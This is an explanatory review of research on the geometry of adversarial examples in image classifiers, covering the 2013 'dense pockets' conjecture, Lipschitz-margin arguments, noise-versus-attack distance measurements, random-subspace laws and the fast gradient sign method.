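# Are adversarial examples isolated points or broad regions? The measurements of 2014 to 2017

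## The conjecture of rare pockets near every image

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it after classifying the original correctly. In the usual illustration, an attacker adjusts the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image-recognition network that had labelled the photograph correctly now labels it an ostrich. Brau, Piras and colleagues recount in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) that computer-security researchers were evading support vector machines and neural networks in much the same way in the early 2010s. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, made the phenomenon famous in deep networks, which pass their input through many layers of computation.

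Szegedy's group could make adversarial examples almost at will for networks that did very well on ordinary test images. To reconcile these facts, they guessed that adversarial examples are extremely rare but lie close to almost every image. Between 2014 and 2017, other researchers found ways to test this geometric claim.

### Images as points

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 brightness values, so it can be treated as a point in a space with 784 dimensions, one for each pixel. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits used in many early experiments, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of this size. Photographs need far more dimensions. *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (Tabacof and Valle, 2015) gives a count of 146,523 for OverFeat, a network that sorts photographs into the thousand ImageNet classes. The input space is the set of all possible images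 of a given size, nearly all of which look like television static.

A classifier assigns a label to every point of the input space. Even an image of random static gets a label, whether or not any label makes sense for it. A neural network computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. The labels divide the input space into regions, one or more for each class, and the surface where two regions meet is a decision boundary.

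A perturbation is the change an attacker adds to an image. For MNIST, it is a list of 784 numbers. A norm measures its size. The L2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The max norm is the largest change to any single pixel. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) preferred the max norm in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* because digital images often use 8 bits per pixel and discard all detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not respond to smaller changes. The two norms can rank perturbations differently. With brightness running from 0 to 1, shifting every pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.1 gives a max norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 0.1 × √784, which is 2.8. Turning one pixel from black to white gives 1 for both norms.

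The boundary distance of an image is the L2 length of the shortest perturbation that takes it across a decision boundary. Researchers usually estimate it by attacking the model and measuring the shortest successful perturbation found. This estimate can be too high, since the search may have missed a shorter perturbation, but it can't be too low.

### What Szegedy and colleagues proposed

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues searched for adversarial examples by starting from a correctly classified image and looking for the smallest perturbation that would change its label to a chosen wrong one. They used an optimisation algorithm called L-BFGS, which also kept every pixel within its valid range. The search worked reliably, which was hard to reconcile with the same networks' low error on images they had not been trained on. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon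 of Adversarial Examples*, later called this the adversarial examples paradox, because the classes seem both to be well separated and to intersect everywhere.

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues wrote that adversarial examples occupy low-probability "pockets" that are hard to find by sampling at random around a given image. In their closing discussion, they suggest a possible explanation. The set of "adversarial negatives" (their term there for adversarial examples) may have extremely low probability, and so rarely or never turn up in a test set, "yet it is dense (much like the rational numbers)", and so lies near virtually every test image. They concede that they "don't have a deep understanding of how often adversarial negatives appears" and leave the question to future research.

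A comparison with random noise made the guess plausible. For one set of MNIST experiments, Szegedy and colleagues trained three small networks on halves of the training images and measured each perturbation by its root-mean-square change per pixel. Optimised perturbations of about 0.06 fooled their target network every time. Gaussian noise, which shifts each pixel independently by a random amount, had little effect even at a standard deviation of 0.1. The networks misclassified 2.6 to 2.8% of the noisy digits, compared with about 2% of the clean ones. Multiplying the perturbation sizes by 28, the square root of the 784 pixels in each image, gives L2 lengths of about 2.8 for the noise and 1.7 for the optimised perturbations. The noise therefore moved a digit more than one and a half times as far.

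A cruder comparison used noise of standard deviation 1, enough to make the digits hardly readable. Accuracy was still 51%. On adversarial digits with a distortion of only 0.063, perfectly legible to a person, the target network scored zero. The statistician Cosma Shalizi presented these results to a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University in November 2014. The slides, which Shalizi posted in 2019 as *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, draw the natural conclusion that the magnitude of the change cannot be what matters, so it must be something about its structure. (They give the noise behind the 51% figure as 0.1, a slip for 1.)

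The controls only partly support the conjecture. Error rose by less than one percentage point, which shows that noise of this size rarely pushes a digit across a decision boundary. Showing that the chance is "extremely low" would require far more samples per image. The controls also added noise to clean images, so they measured how hard it is to enter an adversarial region by accident, not how far the region extends once an attack has reached it.

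### Several claims in one picture

The rational numbers, or fractions, are dense among the real numbers, which means that every interval, however short, contains one. Yet a real number drawn at random from an interval is a fraction with probability zero. To prove this, we can list all the fractions and cover the first with an interval of length ε/2, the second with one of length ε/4, the third with one of length ε/8, and so on. These intervals cover every fraction, and their total length is at most ε, which we can make as small as we like.

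Tanay and Griffin turned the analogy into a classifier that tells positive numbers from negative ones. It gives the right answer for every irrational number and the wrong answer for every fraction. A test set drawn at random from the reals consists of irrationals, so the classifier scores perfectly, but each test number has misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to it. This is the purest form of the pocket picture, which combines several claims that can be true or false separately.

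The searches of 2013 directly support the claim that adversarial examples lie within some fixed small distance of the test images. Simpler geometry, such as a flat boundary running close to the data, would produce the same result. Every image would then have wrongly labelled points a short distance away, and those points would fill the whole far side of the boundary. Tanay and Griffin's explanation, in which the boundary tilts towards the data, is of this kind. Density is a far stronger claim because it requires an adversarial example within any distance of every point, even a millionth of a grey level.

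"Low probability" means different things in the two 2013 passages. In the closing discussion, it refers to the chance of finding an adversarial example among natural images, such as those in a test set. In the remark about pockets, it refers to the chance of hitting one by adding random changes to a given image. The Gaussian-noise controls test only the second. Random noise could easily produce images from a region where natural images never occur, because natural images do not look like digits with noise on them.

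Neither passage calls adversarial examples isolated, but readers soon did. Tabacof and Valle report that early sceptics thought adversarial images were isolated points that only a guided search, with complete access to the model, could reach. In topology, an isolated point of a set has a neighbourhood with no other members, so the term cannot describe a set like the fractions, where every neighbourhood of a member contains infinitely many others. The sceptics used the term more loosely, to mean that an adversarial image has correctly classified images on all sides, so that almost any nudge restores the right label. Fractions are similar in this looser sense, because almost any nudge turns a fraction into an irrational number. Goodfellow and colleagues rejected the conjecture, which they described in similar terms, saying that adversarial examples would "finely tile space" and be common, but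 occur only at very precise locations.

Doubts about the analogy surfaced early. During a discussion of stability at Shalizi's reading group, someone observed that risk, the average error over the data, would not change if a classifier were always wrong on a dense set. Shalizi agreed, and added, "good luck proving that there is a countable dense subset of adversarial dogs". Because such a set would not affect the risk, high test accuracy is compatible with the rational-number picture but is not evidence for it. Another member of the group, David Choi, wondered whether the effect might be generic in very high dimensions, where most points could lie close to some decision boundary unless the classes are very far apart. This explanation would not require the adversarial examples to form a dense set.

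Tanay and Griffin objected that the conjecture did not explain why training would produce a rule as strange as the one in their number-line example, or how the pockets would form. Szegedy and colleagues had pointed only to the strong non-linearity of deep networks. Goodfellow's group soon blamed the reverse, that networks behave too much like linear functions. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) makes the same complaint as Tanay and Griffin, calling it unusual that a network should learn a boundary anything like the distribution of rational and irrational numbers.

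### Why a continuous model cannot behave like the rationals

We can settle the literal version of the analogy without an experiment. A network's label changes abruptly when the input crosses a boundary, but the scores that determine the label change continuously. Brau and colleagues note that every feed-forward network built from standard layers, except attention layers, has a Lipschitz score function, which means there is a constant L such that moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most L × r.

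Suppose a network gives an adversarial example x′ the wrong class w. Let the margin m be w's lead over the runner-up's score, and let L be the most that the gap between any two scores can change per unit of distance. At a distance r from x′ in any direction, w still leads every other class by at least m − Lr, which is positive when r is less than m/L. Every point in the ball of radius m/L around x′ therefore gets the same wrong label. If m is 2 and L is 10, the radius is 0.2.

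Points in this ball count as adversarial examples if they are close enough to the original image for the change to count as small. If x′ is strictly within that limit, at least a smaller ball around it qualifies. So the example is not isolated in either the strict or the loose sense. Gaussian noise also has some chance of landing in the ball because a ball has volume, whereas a real number drawn at random has exactly zero chance of being a fraction.

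The same computation works around a correctly classified image. If the correct class leads by m there, every point within m/L of the image keeps the correct label, so that ball contains no adversarial examples. A dense set would have members in every ball, so the set of adversarial examples is not dense near any image that the network classifies correctly with a positive margin, and these are the images the conjecture was about.

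Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved a version of this result as a guarantee against attacks. Their radius is m/(√2 × L), because their L limits the movement of the whole list of scores, and when the list moves a distance s, the gap between two of its entries can change by up to √2 × s. Brau and colleagues explain that such a guarantee concerns stability and not correctness, so where a model is confidently wrong, it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, needed only continuity to show that an idealised model has a ball of confident, correct predictions around each training point, and they remark in a footnote that a simple theoretical argument refutes the rational-number hypothesis. Continuity alone guarantees that the ball has some radius, and the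 Lipschitz constant gives a value for it.

The guaranteed radius m/L can be tiny. The straightforward way to bound L for a deep network is to multiply the bounds for its layers, but the product is usually far too large, which makes m/L far too small. According to Tsuzuku and colleagues, the radii that earlier work could guarantee from a global Lipschitz constant were smaller than the usual discretisation of images, even for small networks. In an ordinarily trained network, they found that the shortest adversarial perturbation from a standard attack was roughly 80 times the guaranteed radius. They estimated that the computed bound on L was about 40 times the true constant, and that two other gaps contributed factors of 1.13 and 1.82.

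Discretisation also matters because images with 256 brightness levels per pixel form a finite grid in the input space, where the nearest different image is one grey level away. If the ball around an adversarial example is smaller than that, it contains no other image that a file could store. The example would then be isolated in practice, even though the continuity argument is still correct. This is more likely when an attack stops just past the boundary, because the margin there is close to zero.

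A toy construction shows how density can return as a limiting case. In *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks*, Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2021) trained classifiers on just two points, 0 with a negative label and 1 with a positive one, using Chebyshev polynomials, a family of oscillating functions. As the polynomial's degree rises, the classifier changes its answer more often between 0 and 1, and the points where it disagrees with a sensible classifier come to lie close to all the others. At any fixed, small degree, these points form intervals of measurable length, as continuity requires. The construction only partly answers Tanay and Griffin's demand for a mechanism, because its errors are not rare; the oscillating classifier agrees with the sensible one at most half the time.

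### Two uses of the word "dense"

Much of the later literature is confusing because "dense" acquired a second meaning. Szegedy and colleagues used it in the topological sense, in which a dense set has members arbitrarily close to every point but may have no volume. The rational numbers, for example, are dense but fill no interval. Tabacof and Valle ask whether adversarial images are isolated or exist in "dense, compact regions", where "dense" means roughly the opposite, that adversarial images fill the region. Evidence for "dense regions" is therefore evidence against a set that is "dense like the rationals", and "broad region" is a safer name for what Tabacof and Valle meant.

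Barati and colleagues use "dense" in both senses. They report that the discovery of "dense regions" undermined the pocket picture, but later present their own classifier, whose adversarial examples are "dense in the input domain", as support for that picture. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) gets the analogy backwards by describing the rational numbers as not dense from a topological perspective.

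### What was left to measure

Without the literal analogy, the conjecture becomes a question of size. A ball of misclassified inputs surrounds every adversarial example that has a positive margin, but its radius could be a thousandth of the length of the perturbation that produced the example, or many times that length. Tabacof and Valle thought the size mattered in practice, because isolated images or very thin pockets would be much less worrying than large, compact regions. A single radius would not describe a region's shape, because the region might extend far in one direction and be very thin in all the others. It therefore also matters how many independent directions lead into the region from a given image.

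The noise controls of 2013 are still valid, and Brau and colleagues still describe adversarial perturbations as easy to compute but rarely encountered by chance unless they are large. Anyone who holds that adversarial regions are broad has to explain why noise so rarely lands in them.

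## How a region can be both broad and almost never hit by chance

Suppose that near some image the decision boundary is perfectly flat, at distance r from the image, and that everything beyond it gets the wrong label. The misclassified region is then very broad. It fills half of the input space, contains balls of any size, and extends without end in every direction parallel to the boundary. Yet adding random noise a few times longer than r will almost never move the image into it.

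### The flat boundary

Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of the d pixel values. The squared length of the noise is a sum of d terms that average σ², so in high dimensions the length is nearly always close to R = σ√d. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can carry the image across. Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, so this part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, whatever the dimension. The image crosses when that number exceeds r, which happens with probability

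Φ(−r/σ) = Φ(−√d · r/R),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z.

For MNIST, √d is 28. Random noise spreads its length over 784 perpendicular directions, so its component along any one of them is typically 1/28 of the total. If the boundary is at distance r, noise of length 2r typically moves the image only about r/14 towards the boundary or away from it, and crosses it with probability Φ(−14), about 10⁻⁴⁴. The chance of crossing is 3 in 100,000 for noise of length 7r, 1% for 12r and about 16% for 28r. An attacker who knows the right direction can move the image the full length towards the boundary.

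The gap widens as images get larger. Noise must be about 24 times as long as the distance to the boundary to cross it 1% of the time for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each, and about 167 times as long for an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values. The 2013 noise controls are consistent with this. Their noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, so only digits within about 0.3 of a flat boundary had even a one-in-a-thousand chance of crossing it.

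Random sampling can miss broad adversarial regions as reliably as it misses scattered tiny pockets, so its failure to find adversarial examples does not show whether the regions are large or small. Telling the two apart takes a measurement whose result depends on the region's shape.

### Predicting the nearest error from noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, worked backwards from the error rate in noise to the distance of the boundary. If Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ causes errors at a rate μ, a flat boundary must lie at distance −σΦ⁻¹(μ). For example, an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 puts the boundary at 0.23. In three dimensions such noise has a typical length of 0.17, so the nearest error is farther away than a typical noisy copy. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 the typical length is 5.54, about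 24 times the distance to the nearest error.

They then checked the prediction on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate and searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the model's loss and pulls the perturbation back whenever it exceeds a set size. Most of the results were close to the prediction for a flat boundary. The largest departure came from a network that had undergone adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples generated during training. Its boundaries were farther from the images than its error rate under noise implied.

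The agreement is between medians over groups of 50 images, and single images can depart from it widely. For one ImageNet photograph, noise of typical length 31 made the network classify it as "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. If the boundary were flat, that rate would put it at a distance of 0.246 from the photograph. An attack aimed at that class found an error at 0.189, but an attack not restricted to one class found a different error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

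A second test by Ford and colleagues addresses scattered pockets more directly, using the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. For any set that noise hits with probability μ below one half, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest point of the set is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), and a half-space attains this maximum. If the same probability were divided among many tiny pockets throughout the space, a typical noisy image would be much closer to one of them. The medians measured for five networks were near the maximum. This counts against fine scattering, although the measurements used PGD, which follows gradients and could miss very small pockets.

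### Searching inside a random subspace

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, measured how far an input must move before its label changes, instead of how often noise of a fixed length changes it. In their random regime, one picks a direction uniformly at random and moves the input along it, forwards or backwards, until the label changes. In their semi-random regime, one picks m random directions and then looks for the shortest fooling perturbation in the m-dimensional subspace they span. This is the random regime when m = 1 and an ordinary adversarial attack when m = d, the input dimension.

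For a flat boundary, the shortest fooling perturbation inside a random m-dimensional subspace has length about r√(d/m). Let n be the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary. A perturbation crosses the boundary once its component along n reaches r. Inside the subspace, the most efficient direction is that of n's projection onto the subspace. If the projection has length s, the perturbation needs length r/s. Now choose perpendicular axes for the whole space so that m of them span the subspace. The squares of n's d coordinates add to 1, and by symmetry each averages 1/d, so s², which is the sum of m of them, averages m/d. The required length is therefore about r√(d/m).

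*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) established the √d gap between random noise and adversarial perturbations for linear classifiers, and related it to the gap Szegedy's group saw in neural networks. The 2016 theorem extends the result to every m. It bounds the length above and below by constant multiples of √(d/m) × r. The constants depend on m and the certainty required, but not on d, and they approach 1 as m grows. The bounds are loose for a single random direction, because a random line may run almost parallel to the boundary.

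To fool the classifier on an ImageNet photograph, a change in a single random direction must be about 388 times the distance to the nearest decision boundary, which makes it plain to see. If the change can be chosen from a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions, it needs to be only 10 times that distance, and Fawzi and colleagues point out that a change of that size might still be imperceptible. Noise that is "overwhelmingly random and only mildly adversarial" is then enough to fool the classifier.

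This regime is more informative about shape than plain noise is. Suppose the only adversarial region near an image were a ball centred at distance D. A random subspace through the image, with 1% of the dimensions, would typically come no closer to the centre than D × √0.99, or about 0.995D. It would miss the ball unless the ball's radius were almost as large as D. If attacks inside such subspaces nearly always succeed with perturbations of modest length, either the regions are very wide or there are extremely many small ones.

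### What the networks did

Fawzi and colleagues tested the law on LeNet, a small convolutional network, with MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on two larger networks, VGG-F and VGG-19, with ImageNet. For each network they took 1,000 images, drew a fresh random subspace for every image, and compared the shortest fooling perturbation found inside the subspace with the shortest found anywhere. They reported the average ratio divided by √(d/m). Multiplying that factor back in gives the average length as a multiple of the boundary distance:

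| m/d | Flat boundary | LeNet, MNIST | LeNet, CIFAR-10 | VGG-F, ImageNet | VGG-19, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.02 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1/16 | 4 | 4.04 | 4.08 | 4.08 | 4.08 |
| 1/36 | 6 | 6.18 | 6.24 | 6.18 | 6.12 |
| 1/64 | 8 | 8.08 | 8.48 | 8.24 | 8.24 |
| 1/100 | 10 | 10.5 | 11.0 | 10.4 | 10.4 |

The averages stay within 10% of the prediction for a flat boundary. Individual images vary more, especially on MNIST, where the standard deviation at m/d = 1/100 was about a third of the predicted value, compared with 6 to 8% on ImageNet. This difference is expected from the theorem, because the length of a projection fluctuates less in a larger subspace, and a hundredth of the dimensions is about 1,505 for an ImageNet photograph but only about 8 for an MNIST digit.

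They also tried a subspace that was not strictly random, made up of combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various positions and sizes. The input had about 228 times as many dimensions as this subspace, so the law gives a factor of about 15. A faint overlay of these words, invisible in the published picture, changed the network's answer.

### How flat the boundary has to be

Real boundaries curve, and curvature could make the law wrong in either direction. A boundary that wraps around the image is easier to reach sideways than a flat one, while a boundary that bends away is harder to reach, and a small random subspace may miss the region entirely.

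To measure curvature, Fawzi and colleagues take a point on the boundary between two classes and fit the largest possible ball that touches the boundary there and lies wholly on one side. They do the same on the other side and keep the smaller radius. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the smallest radius found anywhere on that boundary. A flat boundary has κ = 0, and a sphere of radius ρ has κ = 1/ρ. The law still holds, with slightly wider constants, if κr is at most about 0.2 × m/d, where r is the distance to the boundary. This means the boundary's radius of curvature must be at least about 5 × d/m times that distance.

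Geometry explains the form of this condition. At a distance s from the point of contact, a circle of curvature κ is about κs²/2 away from its tangent. The search inside the subspace travels about √(d/m) × r, so by then the boundary is roughly κr²d/(2m) away from its tangent. The condition keeps this gap to at most a tenth of r. It becomes stricter as the subspace shrinks, because the search has to go farther. With 1% of the dimensions, the radius of curvature must be at least 500 times the boundary distance. For a single random direction in an ImageNet photograph, it must be more than 750,000 times the boundary distance.

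The condition applies separately to each pair of classes, and only to boundaries near enough to matter. Corners where three classes meet, which even linear classifiers have, do not violate it.

Because κ is hard to estimate in high dimensions, Fawzi and colleagues did not compute it for real networks. They instead drew two-dimensional slices through the input space, each containing an image, its shortest fooling perturbation and a random direction. The boundaries looked nearly straight except at the corners, and the curvature seen in the slices was low enough for the theorem to apply to subspaces with a thousandth of the dimensions. But κ is a worst case over the whole boundary, and random slices will hardly ever contain the few directions in which the boundary bends most. The measured ratio does not prove that κ is low either. Low curvature implies the √(d/m) ratio, but finding that ratio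 shows only that the boundary is close enough to flat in most random directions to produce it.

*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) replaced the curvature condition with a weaker one, which may be all the law needs. The boundary need only lie between two parallel planes over the range that the noise reaches, and the results still hold if a small share of points breaks this rule. The weaker condition suits ordinary networks better, since many of them are built from piecewise linear units, which leave creases in the boundary where the curvature κ is infinite.

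*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) has since computed curvature directly, on CIFAR-10 networks with smooth units instead of piecewise linear ones. For each of 50 test images, the researchers found ten perpendicular adversarial directions and measured the boundary's curvature where each one meets it. The boundary curved notably more within the subspace of adversarial directions than within random subspaces. Random slices therefore understate the curvature along the directions that attackers use, though they are the right choice for testing the √(d/m) law.

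Paiton and colleagues found that in ordinarily trained networks, the boundary near an image tends on average to curve away from it. This would make fooling perturbations in a random subspace slightly longer than the flat model predicts. In the 2016 measurements they were longer, by 4 to 10% in the smallest subspaces, but the same excess would appear if the attack found the minimum less reliably within a subspace than in the full space. Adversarial training flattened the boundaries, and the training method affected curvature far more than architecture or test accuracy did.

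### Attack budgets and other norms

The 2016 experiments looked at the shortest perturbation under the L2 norm. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) instead limited the perturbation's size to a budget ε and recorded how often an attack succeeded. They attacked a small convolutional network on MNIST, ResNet9 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 on ImageNet. For ImageNet they used 10,000 validation images, eight budgets and eight subspace dimensions. They defined a separate subspace for each image by randomly selecting which pixel values the attack could change. On MNIST they also tried subspaces in arbitrary directions and got similar results.

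Success dropped substantially only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the dimensions. Plotting success against budget gave one curve for each subspace dimension, and the curves had almost the same shape, differing only in horizontal scale. In the L2 norm, multiplying the budget by √(m/d) made them coincide. The 2016 law therefore holds here for the whole range of success rates, not just for an average length.

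In the max norm, the right multiplier was m/d, without the square root. An attacker with 1% of the dimensions therefore needs about 10 times the L2 budget but 100 times the max-norm budget. A linear score with a weight wᵢ on each pixel shows why. Under a max-norm budget ε, changing a pixel can move the score by up to ε|wᵢ|, so a random 1% of the pixels gives on average 1% of the total effect. Under an L2 budget ε, the greatest possible effect is ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and a random 1% of the pixels gives about a tenth of that. For the general p-norm, which is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute changes, the multiplier is (m/d)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

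The rule is less reliable at p = 1, where the budget limits the sum of all the changes. The best attack on a linear score then changes only the pixel with the largest weight. The exponent becomes zero, which implies that the dimension of the subspace doesn't matter, but a small random set of pixels will usually leave out the most influential ones. The measured curves came together for large subspaces and separated for small ones. Godfrey and colleagues trust these results less, because on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet success fell at the largest budgets, a sign that the attack was failing. Even for the other norms they had to choose step sizes carefully, because with some standard settings the attack stopped well short of its budget and made small subspaces look safer than they are.

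The choice of norm matters less for random noise. Franceschi and colleagues showed that for a typical flat boundary, the noise must exceed the shortest fooling perturbation by a factor of order √d in every ℓp norm with p above 1, including the max norm. Measurements of VGG-19 on ImageNet closely matched their estimate. The result also applies to rounding, which acts much like random noise with a limited max norm. When the researchers stored photographs with eight brightness levels (3 bits), most kept their label, even though the pictures were visibly coarser.

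### Slices without a budget, and newer models

In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) took random slices of the input space through CIFAR-10 training images. They searched each slice, with no limit on perturbation size, for a point that a residual network would assign to a chosen class with high confidence. For every class, the search reached 50% confidence in slices with fewer than about 70 of the input space's 3,072 dimensions. Two flat subspaces generally meet only if their dimensions add up to at least that of the whole space. Applying this rule to the class regions gives each one an effective dimension above 3,000. Even so, random sampling within the slices would be very unlikely to find such points.

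Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, extended the question to larger models. They started with images of random static, adjusted each one until the model assigned it to a class with more than 90% confidence, and counted how many directions the resulting images varied in. For a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, the count was about 3,060 of 3,072, compared with roughly 10 for real photographs of one class. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it was over 130,000 of 150,528. For CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, they used a threshold of similarity to a caption instead of class confidence, and the count was over 135,000. The count was about the same for a meaningless string of letters as for the caption "a photo of a bedroom".

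These counts are weaker evidence of breadth than they seem. Random static already varies in nearly every direction, and if each starting image needs only a small adjustment, the finished images keep that variation. Thin pockets close to every image of static would produce equally high counts. The counts do show that points of any class lie near almost any starting image, which is the undisputed part of the 2013 conjecture. The 2022 slices don't have this weakness, because a small random slice would miss thin pockets unless there were enormous numbers of them.

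The two studies also differ on how dimension relates to robustness. Fort and colleagues found that class regions had a higher dimension in networks that coped better with corrupted images. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 networks and found a lower dimension in those that withstood adversarial attacks better. Both findings may hold, because the studies measured different kinds of dimension and robustness, but a higher dimension does not necessarily mean greater vulnerability.

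### What would break the flat model

The calculations above treat the input space as unlimited, but pixel values in real images have a minimum and a maximum. Most MNIST pixels are already near one of these limits. When Paiton and colleagues followed random directions within six-dimensional adversarial subspaces of an ordinarily trained MNIST network, the boundary lay outside the valid range 90% of the time. Much of the half-space beyond a flat boundary may therefore contain no valid images. The problem is milder for CIFAR-10, where at least 40% of the boundary points in such subspaces were valid images.

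The √(d/m) factor also holds only for a subspace that has no special relation to the boundary. In *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022), the deciding quantity is how much of the model's gradient, the direction in which its score changes fastest, lies within the subspace. A random subspace captures about √(m/d) of it. A subspace perpendicular to the gradient captures none of it, so moving within that subspace brings the image no closer to a flat boundary. A subspace built from directions shared by the gradients of many images can capture far more than a random one of the same size. Noise can also have a special relation to the boundary. Franceschi and colleagues added noise only to nearly white pixels and found that images with many such pixels sometimes withstood more noise than the paper's upper bound allowed. They suggest this happens because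 white pixels often belong to the background, so their positions are related to the direction of the boundary.

A greater weakness is that a shallow region could give almost the same results as a deep one. Suppose that the wrong label held only in a layer just behind the boundary, a tenth of r thick, and that the right label returned beyond it. The shortest fooling perturbations would be the same as for a half-space, in the full space and in every subspace. On MNIST, noise of length 2r would land in the layer almost exactly as often as in the half-space, because only about a billionth of the noise that crossed the boundary would go past the layer. The results would differ noticeably only with much stronger noise. At length 28r, 2.3% of the noise would land in the layer, compared with 16% in the half-space.

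The noise tests by Ford and colleagues rule out extremely thin layers, unless many of them surround each image. A single layer a hundredth of r thick would catch at most 0.24% of the noise at any strength, but their networks reached error rates of 1%. For anything thicker, the √(d/m) law describes only the near face of the region, which is wide and nearly flat. Measuring how far the region extends behind that face requires crossing the boundary and continuing beyond it.

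## Line scans along the gradient-sign direction

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image in a straight line across and past a decision boundary, recording the model's scores along the way. They took the direction from a theory of why adversarial examples exist, which also predicts what the scores should look like beyond the boundary.

### Many small changes that add up

The linear explanation starts from a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Mathematicians call this sum the dot product of the weights w and the image x, and write it w·x. If an attacker adds a perturbation η, the score becomes

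w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η,

so it changes by w·η whatever the image was. Suppose that no pixel may change by more than ε. The score rises most if the attacker moves every pixel by the full ε, up where its weight is positive and down where its weight is negative. In symbols, η = ε sign(w). Each pixel then adds ε times the size of its weight. With n pixels and an average weight of size m, the score rises by εmn.

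For example, suppose a classifier separates 3s from 7s among the 784-pixel MNIST digits, with weights of average size 0.02. A positive score means 3, and some image of a 3 scores +2, which the logistic formula converts to a probability of 88%. An attacker who may change each pixel by 0.25 can lower the score by an average of only 0.005 per pixel, but by 3.92 across all 784 pixels. The new score is −1.92, and the probability of a 3 drops to 13%.

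The signs of the pixel changes have to match the signs of the weights. If all weights have size 0.02, moving each pixel up or down by 0.25 at random would typically change the score by only about 0.14, which is 28 times less than with matching signs. Random noise near a flat boundary falls short by the same factor.

Adding pixels increases the change in the score without increasing the max norm of the perturbation. If the average weight stayed at 0.02 in a classifier for ImageNet photographs with 150,528 values, shifting each value by one grey level out of 255 would move the score by almost 12. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to "accidental steganography", where steganography means hiding a message inside a picture. The model responds to a faint pattern that matches its weights, even though much stronger patterns are present.

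Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close to it because designers, to make training easier, choose components that behave linearly. A rectified linear unit passes on positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A maxout unit returns the largest of several linear functions. Even sigmoid units, which have an S-shaped response, operate mostly near the straight middle of the S when well tuned.

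### The fast gradient sign method

If a network is nearly linear around an image, its gradient there can stand in for the weights. Let J(θ, x, y) be the loss of a model with parameters θ on an image x with correct label y. The gradient of J with respect to x lists how fast the loss would rise with each pixel value. The fast gradient sign method uses the perturbation

η = ε sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

which moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. It needs one gradient, which costs about as much as a single training step on that image, whereas the attack of 2013 ran an optimisation for every image. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, an ε of 0.007 was enough to turn a panda into a gibbon. That is the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image after the network's conversion to real numbers.

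Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on several kinds of model:

| Model | Images | ε | Error rate | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier (linear) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Preprocessing had given the CIFAR-10 pixel values a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so ε was about a fifth of a standard deviation. The RBF (radial basis function) network scores a class by the distance between the image and a stored template, and the score falls in every direction away from the template. Under attack the network made many mistakes, but its confidence in them was almost zero, compared with 60.6% on clean images. One would expect this under the linear explanation, because the network's scores cannot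 keep rising along a line.

Goodfellow's group fixed ε in advance and took the same step size from every test image, without checking where the step would land. On MNIST, moving 784 pixels by 0.25 gives an L2 length of 7, about four times the average length of the optimised perturbations of 2013, though those were for different networks. The maxout network misclassified about nine in ten of the resulting images. This fits poorly with the idea that adversarial examples occupy tiny pockets surrounded by correctly classified images, because such a step would then usually end between pockets.

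Treating the image as a vector and rotating it by a small angle towards the gradient also reliably produced adversarial examples.

### Scanning the line

Goodfellow and colleagues scanned a line in input space through one MNIST image of a 4, using a maxout network that had not undergone adversarial training. They took the signs of the loss gradient at the original image and added ε times this pattern of signs to the image for a range of values of ε. Positive values move the image in the direction that initially raises the loss, and negative values move it the opposite way. At each point they recorded the network's score for each of the ten digits, before the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, and plotted the scores against ε.

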